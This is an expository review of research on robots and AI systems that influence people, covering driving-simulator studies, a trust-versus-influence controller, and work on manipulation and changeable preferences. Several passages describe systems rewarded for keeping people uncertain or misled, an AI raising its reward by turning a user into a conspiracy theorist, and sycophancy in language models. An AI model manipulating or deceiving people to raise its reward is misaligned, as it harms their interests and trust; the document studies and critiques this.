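The experiments described so far tested whether a robot can influence people. Sagheb and colleagues measured how long the influence lasts when the same person interacts with the same robot many times, and found that people soon learn to avoid being influenced. The team then built robots that influenced people for longer, partly by being harder to predict. A later study found that people trust such robots less.

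### How drivers learned to get round the car

The first test used the leader-follower method of the 2016 driving planner. Each participant encountered an autonomous car 12 times on a simulated highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online, watching the start of each encounter and choosing whether to yield or pass. Ten others drove with a steering wheel and pedals. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) first reported this study.

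The car earned more reward the slower the human driver went, and lost 10 for a collision. It assumed that the driver earned reward for speed and lost 100 for a collision. The car therefore planned as if the driver would do far more than it would to avoid a crash.

This worked at first, but the effect faded. Online participants passed the car significantly more often in their last encounters than in their first (Z = −5.798, p < 0.001). The roundabout was an exception, because people rarely yielded there to begin with. In-person drivers got significantly further along the road by the end (t(29) = −5.952, p < 0.001), because they had learned to anticipate and avoid the car's manoeuvres.

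There was no comparison group driving alongside a car that wasn't designed to influence them, so some of this improvement could come from practice. Practice is a less likely explanation for the in-person drivers, who had first practised alone until they consistently reached expert-level scores.

Sagheb and colleagues argue that latent-strategy methods such as LILI share the planner's weakness, because they assume that a partner always changes strategy by the same rule. If a driver gets tired of yielding to merges and starts speeding up instead, the robot has to learn the new pattern from experience.

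The evidence for this argument comes from three simulated tasks, in which the new method influenced simulated people significantly more often than a latent-strategy method by Parekh and Losey. The simulated people changed their rules during the test, which the new method was designed to handle. The comparison did not include LILI.

### A model in which the rules also change

The new method assumes that the robot cannot directly observe a person's current strategy, such as driving defensively, or the rules by which the person changes strategy, such as slowing down whenever the car merges. The robot's actions can alter both.

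In one simulation, if a robot car merged in front of the driver in more than three of their last six encounters, the driver stopped reacting to the car and began to act first, expecting the car to react. A crash made the driver cautious again. A robot that models these changes can predict that another merge would slow the driver now but weaken the robot's influence later.

Since the robot can't observe the strategy or the rules, it assigns a probability to each possibility and updates these probabilities after each of the person's actions. It looks for the actions with the highest expected reward over the whole series of encounters. Solving this exactly is impractical for most realistic problems, so Sagheb and colleagues used an approximate solver. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of people, and they tested only one person at a time.

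Twenty people then drove against three controllers: the original planner, the same planner with random noise added to its actions, and the new method. They faced each controller 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. All three controllers slowed drivers down or made them yield at first, but only the new method still did so at the end. Drivers made significantly less progress against it than against either alternative (p < 0.001). The reported degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis treated 600 encounters from 20 people as independent observations, so the p-values are probably too small.

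Participants rated the new controller harder to predict than the other two, and said they changed their driving more in response to it. They found the car with random noise easier to predict than the new controller, and still learned to get round it.

A study with a drone tested unpredictability more directly. Eleven people walked across a room to fetch blocks, crossing the drone's path 25 times with each of two controllers. One controller gave the drone extra reward for keeping the person uncertain about its aims. In practice, the drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when the person was very close. It spent significantly less time backing away than it did with the original planner (p < 0.001), which means people yielded to it more.

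In the 2022 paper, Sagheb and colleagues write openly that robots "may mislead humans" to maintain influence. In their example, a driver should remain unsure whether the car is trying to avoid a collision.

### The trade-off between influence and trust

Mun and colleagues measured how this unpredictability affects trust. Their controller, BAIT, estimates whether a driver sees the car as assertive or likely to give way. It then weighs two costs:

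cost = β · C_influence + (1 − β) · C_trust

The influence cost is low when the driver can't tell whether the car will yield, and the trust cost is low when the driver is confident that it will. BAIT rules out plans with too much risk of a collision or a failed merge, then chooses a remaining plan with a low total cost.

Thirty people drove a simulated car through 20 merges with each of three versions. The transparent version had β = 0 and the maximum-influence version had β = 1. A third version switched between these settings from one merge to the next. It used β = 1 when fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded, or when it estimated that the driver expected it to yield.

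| Median rating, from 1 to 7 | Transparent | Switching | Maximum influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that the car would behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Drivers made the most progress against the transparent car, and their progress increased over the 20 merges as they learned to exploit its yielding. The switching version held them back significantly more than the transparent car did (p < 0.01). Mun and colleagues found no significant difference between the switching and maximum-influence versions (p = 0.811), and from this they conclude that the two were equally effective. That is weaker evidence than a direct test of equivalence, and in their simulations the switching version was significantly less effective than the maximum-influence version. The switching version's median trust rating was still below the middle of the scale.

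The trade-off arises because a driver who knows what the car will do can plan around it, while an uncertain driver tends to slow down for safety. The same uncertainty makes the car harder to trust. Mun and colleagues simulated a predictable but assertive car, which does not give way, like a train at a level crossing. It held drivers back no better than the transparent, yielding car did. They conclude that influence depends on unpredictability.

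However, the researchers had programmed the simulated driver to become aggressive after being certain about the car for some time, whether or not the driver expected it to yield. The result therefore follows largely from that rule. The study with people didn't include a predictable, assertive car, so it can't show whether people trusted the transparent version because they could predict it or because it gave way.

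### When influence becomes manipulation

Sagheb and colleagues' definition of influence leaves out the person's interests, so it does not distinguish between a car that steers a driver away from danger and one that merely makes the driver late, as long as both cars earn more reward.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) found no agreed definition of manipulation but identified four elements on which definitions depend: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

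A system has an incentive to change people if doing so increases its reward during training. LILI has this incentive because its objective counts reward from later interactions, and SILI's stability reward adds another. The incentive is more explicit in the later controllers. The 2025 car gained reward when the driver slowed down, and BAIT's influence setting favours plans that leave the driver uncertain.

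Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if people can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, which doesn't require it to have a mind. The 2025 and 2026 controllers fit this definition well because they predict how a person will react to possible actions and choose an action accordingly. LILI and SILI are harder to classify because their trained policies act without explicitly working through the partner's future reactions. One possible test is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects on people. LILI would probably learn different behaviour with a partner who reacted differently, which is some evidence of intent in this limited sense.

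Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their terms, influence that people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. A car that pulls in front of a driver and forces them to brake is closer to coercion, because the driver can see what is happening. The drone is a clearer case of covertness, since it was rewarded for obscuring its aims. LILI and SILI aren't rewarded for concealment, but they don't have to disclose their aims either. In the block-stacking study that used SILI, participants did not know which tower the robot was trying to get them to build.

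The last element, harm, is the hardest to judge. One test is whether the person would have been better off if the system had not acted. In the 20-driver study, a participant's progress raised their score and lowered the car's reward, so slowing them down left them worse off unless it prevented a collision. BAIT's influence setting also made people less comfortable. LILI and SILI could help or harm a partner, depending on the task.

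Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation, which avoids having to judge whether it is harmful. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include a program that chooses maths exercises to help students learn. People can also consent to being influenced, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to study more.

### Why adding the person's preferences is not enough

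One apparent solution is to include the person's satisfaction in the robot's reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how this can go wrong. They use θ for everything about a person that affects how they judge an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A system that collects the person's judgement at each step maximises

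Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where θₜ is the person's state of mind at step t. Designers usually assume that θ never changes. If the system's actions can change it, however, the system can increase its total reward by making the person easier to satisfy.

In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first exposure scores −100 but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores 100. Influencing Bob therefore gives a positive total score from the third step onwards. Bob ends up satisfied with a system he would have rejected at the start.

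Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for simple cases in which a person's preferences can change permanently. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by causing the change. Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem, because some influence raises reward immediately. Clickbait, for example, attracts a user now and damages their trust later, so a system that ignores the future is still rewarded for using it.

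They then compared eight objectives:

| What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| the person's judgement at each moment | rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| the person's judgement at the end | ignores what the person wanted earlier |
| the person's judgement at the start | can lock in old preferences |
| the judgements the person would have made without the system | gives up on helping the person develop better preferences |
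| judgement at each moment, without altering how preferences would otherwise develop | may allow the system to do very little |
| judgement of the present step only | still allows influence that pays off at once |
| judgement by one set of preferences chosen as correct | requires someone to decide which preferences are correct |
| outcomes that no possible version of the person rates below having no system | may allow only inaction |

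Every objective either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical in some settings. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers may have to make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. Their small, invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would in practice.

They connect the problem to existing language models. Developers often train these models on people's ratings of finished answers, which resembles maximising people's final judgement. This can reward a model for flattering people, and researchers have already documented such sycophancy.

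Carroll and colleagues cite LILI as work on beneficial influence in settings where the goal is unambiguous. This fits a robot whose only task is to block a puck, but not a car and a driver with different goals.

### The case for deliberate influence

Robots will influence people even if nobody plans it. If an autonomous car always gives way, drivers may learn to drive aggressively around it, as some did with BAIT's transparent version. The car may also be unable to merge if nobody lets it in. Carroll and colleagues argue that most AI systems that interact with people will affect those people's preferences, and that leaving this effect out of the model does more harm than good.

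Designers also need to predict influence to limit it. A system can't avoid changing someone's preferences without some estimate of how they would have developed otherwise. BAIT shows how a model of influence can be used to limit influence, since setting β to 0 makes the same controller favour transparency.

Influence can also benefit people directly. A driver who yields may avoid a crash, and at the intersection in the 20-driver study, the new controller had significantly fewer collisions than the other two. Educational programs and therapy chatbots are useful largely because they change the people who use them.

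The first two arguments are strong reasons to model influence, but they don't justify rewarding it. If a car predicts that merging will force another driver to brake, it can wait. The collision result doesn't show that influencing drivers is safer than leaving them alone, because all three controllers were rewarded for slowing the driver down.

How much the person benefits depends heavily on what the robot uses its influence for. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, applied one technique to a cooperative task and a competitive one. The robot guides a person towards a "critical decision point", where people with different goals would act differently, so the person's next action helps reveal their goal. It finds these points by comparing the actions it predicts for each possible goal.

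In the cooperative task, a robot helps someone cook one of 30 meals without knowing which. It might fetch ingredients that salad and stew have in common, then leave the person to add the kale. Whether the person puts the kale in a bowl or a pan suggests whether they are making salad or stew. In simulation, the pair needed an average of 0.7 steps more than the 18.7 required, compared with 7 to 11 extra steps for the other methods.

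In the competitive task, hide-and-seek, the robot lets the hider see it so that they flee towards a decision point. It then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes next so it can intercept them. With physical robots, this strategy caught the hider in an average of 27 time steps, compared with 51 and 66 for two simpler strategies.

Ghose and colleagues tested the technique only on simulated people and on researchers playing the human role. It also assumes that the robot has a list of possible goals and that the person's goal never changes during the task. The cook benefits when the robot discovers their goal, but the hider loses out. The hider is also more likely to be caught if they don't realise the robot is watching. Unlike a driver who meets an autonomous car on a public road, the hider has at least agreed to play against the robot.
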